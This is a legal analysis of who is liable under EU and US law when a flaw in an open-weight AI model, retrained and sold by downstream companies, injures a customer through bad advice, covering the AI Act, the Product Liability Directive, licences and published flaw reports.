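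Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act's exemption for AI systems released under free licences. Cedar can't use this exemption because it sells its app. Cedar's main duty would be to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI.

Stricter rules cover high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on one, substantially modifies one, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use. Amendments made in 2026 require the original provider to tell the new one about "known limitations and failure modes". This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the documentation may be enough to specify this.

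A company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model also needs a written agreement with the supplier about what information it will get. The exemption for suppliers of most free software does not cover suppliers of general-purpose models. This requirement seems hard to apply to a model that thousands of strangers download. CERRE, a Brussels research centre, warns in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) that real supply chains are often "far more complex and dynamic" than the roles in the Act.

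The high-risk rules would not have applied in July 2027 anyway. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026), the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside other products.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The customer's best route to compensation is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), under which manufacturers must pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. The directive treats software as a product, whether people install it or use it online, and the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer.

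The directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. In May, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date from 9 December. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, but a substantially modified version counts as a new product.

EU countries also have to write the directive into national law by 9 December, and many are late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished, and found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. The Bundestag passed Germany's law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament as of 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue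 Produkthaftung* (2026). Private parties generally can't sue each other under a directive their country hasn't adopted, so an Austrian customer might have to rely on the older law.

The German customer would have to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A court can order the companies to hand over relevant evidence, which would include test records, and must presume a defect if they refuse. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused her injury.

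The companies could reply that the app gave her bad information, and that information is not a product. In a 2021 case against the Austrian newspaper publisher Krone, a reader had followed a printed health tip that mistakenly said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product. The new directive still excludes information, but according to its recitals, a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. Cedar's app composed its answer in response to her question, so the error looks more like a software malfunction than a misprint. She probably has the better argument, but no court has yet applied the new directive to a chatbot.

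Cedar is the easiest company to hold liable because it sold the app under its own name. It is also answerable for the components it built into the app, including free ones. A warning in the terms of use would not have been enough, since it would not make a defective product safe. The directive is stricter on this point than the 2024 DEF CON contest, where Ai2 could settle a flaw report by rewording OLMo's model card.

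Birch is liable as the manufacturer of a defective component. A company that substantially modifies someone else's product can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part it didn't affect. Birch could run the tester's 20 prompts on Alder's January weights and on its own version. If both fail on the same 14, Birch probably inherited the flaw. But retraining adjusts parameters throughout a model, so a court would have to decide whether a behaviour can be an unaffected "part". The recitals also make companies answerable for free software they build into commercial products, which further weakens Birch's defence.

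Alder's position depends on why it published the model. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Uploading software to a public repository isn't commercial in itself, and non-profit organisations are normally outside the directive. So if Alder were a research institute like Ai2, the customer probably couldn't claim against it. If Alder gave the model away to attract customers for its paid hosting service, a court could well treat the release as commercial, since the directive covers products that companies supply free for business reasons. It is also unclear whether weights published without the training code and data count as open-source software.

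The customer can claim the full €60,000 from any one of the liable companies, which can then seek contributions from the others under national law. If a court divided the amount equally, each of the three would pay €20,000. If Alder were exempt, Birch and Cedar would pay €30,000 each. Cedar could then have to pay the full amount if Birch were a small company and Cedar had agreed to waive any claim for contribution from it.

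The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal files, but not property or data used for work. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand would be liable for harm to people but not for money the agent lost. Victims of discrimination, or a law firm that relied on invented statutes, would have to sue under a contract or some other law.

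### Negligence and product claims in the United States

If the customer lived in the United States, state law would govern most of her case, and courts have decided few similar cases. To win a negligence claim, she would have to prove that a company owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her injury. Her case against Cedar is fairly strong, because it sold cleaning advice without checking how the app handled the brand names its customers use. Against Alder, she would have to prove that it owed a duty to a stranger two companies away. Alder would also argue that Birch's retraining and Cedar's failure to update broke the chain of causation. This argument works best when the later conduct was unforeseeable, but a developer that publishes weights for people to alter should expect them to be altered.

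A product-liability claim may not require proof of carelessness, but it requires a product, a commercial supplier and a defect. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, defines products mainly as physical goods and includes other things only if people distribute and use them similarly enough. In many states the customer would also have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Alder's corrected model is good evidence that such a design existed.

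American courts have been reluctant to treat bad advice as a defective product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product. The court suggested that software might be different. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to bring product liability claims over the design of a Character.AI chatbot after her son's death (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*). The judge also let her pursue claims against Google as the alleged maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on either point.

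The component question matters most to Alder. Under the *Restatement*, the maker of a component is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in fitting it into the finished product. Alder took no part in building Cedar's app, so the customer would have to show that a general-purpose model is defective in itself if it overlooks brand names. She would also have to show that Alder was in the business of distributing products, which is harder to show when the model is free, particularly if it comes from a university or charity.

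Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. None of Alder, Birch and Cedar could use that defence there, but the law doesn't settle how a court should divide the blame among them.

### What the licences disclaim

OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache License 2.0, and Ai2 used the same licence for OLMo. Under this licence, developers provide the work "as is", without warranties, and users are responsible for deciding whether it suits their purpose. The licence excludes contributors' liability for damages under any legal theory, including negligence, except where the law requires otherwise or they have accepted liability in writing. A company that passes the work on may offer its customers a warranty, but only on its own behalf.

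Meta's licence for Llama 3.3 has similar disclaimers, which also cover the model's output. Its limit on damages is narrower than Apache's, covering lost profits and indirect losses but not direct ones. However, users must also indemnify Meta, or cover its losses, if a third party brings a claim over their use or distribution of the model. Companies whose products already had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out need separate permission from Meta. That restriction may disqualify Llama from the AI Act's exemption for open models.

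The customer didn't agree to either licence, so these terms can't bar her claim against the developer. Cedar couldn't protect itself by copying them into its own terms of use either, because the directive forbids contracts that limit a company's liability to an injured person, and American courts generally don't let a seller's disclaimer bar a product claim for personal injury.

The licences matter more when the companies divide the damages among themselves. Under Apache's terms, Cedar would struggle to recover anything from Alder. Under terms like Meta's, Alder could try to make Cedar or Birch repay any damages the customer had won from Alder. National or state law would determine whether a court enforced those terms.

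### What a published finding changes

Alder published the tester's report before Cedar launched its app. Birch and Cedar may never have read it, but the directive does not excuse them for that. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, but the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, whatever the company knew. A public flaw report is accessible, so Cedar could not use this defence. Alder released its model before the report existed, but it would struggle too, because the flaw could be found by trying 20 prompts, which required no new scientific knowledge. Reed Smith notes that Finland excludes the defence altogether.

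Publication would not transfer Alder's responsibility to Birch or Cedar. If the directive covers Alder, it remains liable to the customer for a flaw that was in the model from the start, even though another company's failure to act contributed to her injury. But a court can't find the old version defective solely because a corrected one exists, so Alder has less reason to fear publishing a repair.

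In the United States, a published finding can shift more of the blame. Judge Learned Hand's formula, from a 1947 case, treats a company as careless if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a filter would cost Cedar $20,000 and an injury would cost $100,000. If Cedar could reasonably put the chance of an injury at 5 per cent, the expected harm is $5,000 and it may go without the filter. After a report that the model failed on 14 of 20 prompts, a reasonable estimate might be 40 per cent, which would raise the expected harm to $40,000 and make skipping the filter careless.

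A court could reach the same conclusion if Cedar hadn't read the report but a reasonable company would have. A notice in the model's repository would therefore count for more than a post on social media. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama goes further by requiring users to tell the people who use their systems about known dangers. In most states a jury can divide fault, so it would probably assign more to Cedar and less to Alder. Alder might still have had a duty to warn users after release. Under the *Restatement* this duty depends partly on whether a supplier can identify and reach those users, and Alder could at least have contacted the large hosting companies.

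This gives an open-weight developer in the United States a reason to publish what testers find, because its users can repair the model themselves and may share the blame if they don't. The developer of a closed model has less to gain from publishing, since only the developer can change the model. A state can also use a developer's published findings against it, as California's suit against OpenAI shows. Under the EU directive, avoiding tests doesn't protect a developer, because a manufacturer is equally liable for a defect whether it found the defect or never looked for it.

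### Whether to spare open developers

The directive excludes non-commercial software to protect research and innovation, according to its recitals. A non-profit developer earns nothing from Cedar's app, can't see how Cedar uses the model and can't withdraw the model. Cedar knows its customers, can add a filter within days and can include insurance in its price. If non-profits had to insure against every possible use, fewer would publish weights, and outsiders would have fewer models to test without permission.

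The argument against exempting original developers from liability is that they can often prevent the harm most cheaply. Suppose the developer Alder could have corrected a flaw before release for €200,000, while 400 companies that build on its model would each need to spend €5,000 on a filter. The filters would cost €2 million if every company added one, and some won't. Only Alder could have changed the original training data. An exemption can also leave the victim with nobody to sue except a bankrupt start-up.

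Politicians are also having this argument about AI developers in general. The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new law in October 2026. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared a harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, where everyone would expect the manufacturer to pay. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full set of rules. But a fine under the AI Act would not pay the hospital bill of the customer in the example.

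The directive's distinction between commercial and non-commercial supply seems fairer than exempting every open model. A company that gives away weights to sell hosting can spread the cost of injuries across its paying customers, while a research institute can't. But an institute's model can be as dangerous as a company's. The AI Act partly addresses this by giving no exemption to open models with systemic risk, whoever publishes them. Below the systemic-risk level, a non-profit could release a model with a flaw it knew about, and neither the directive nor the Act's rules on general-purpose models would require it to warn anyone.
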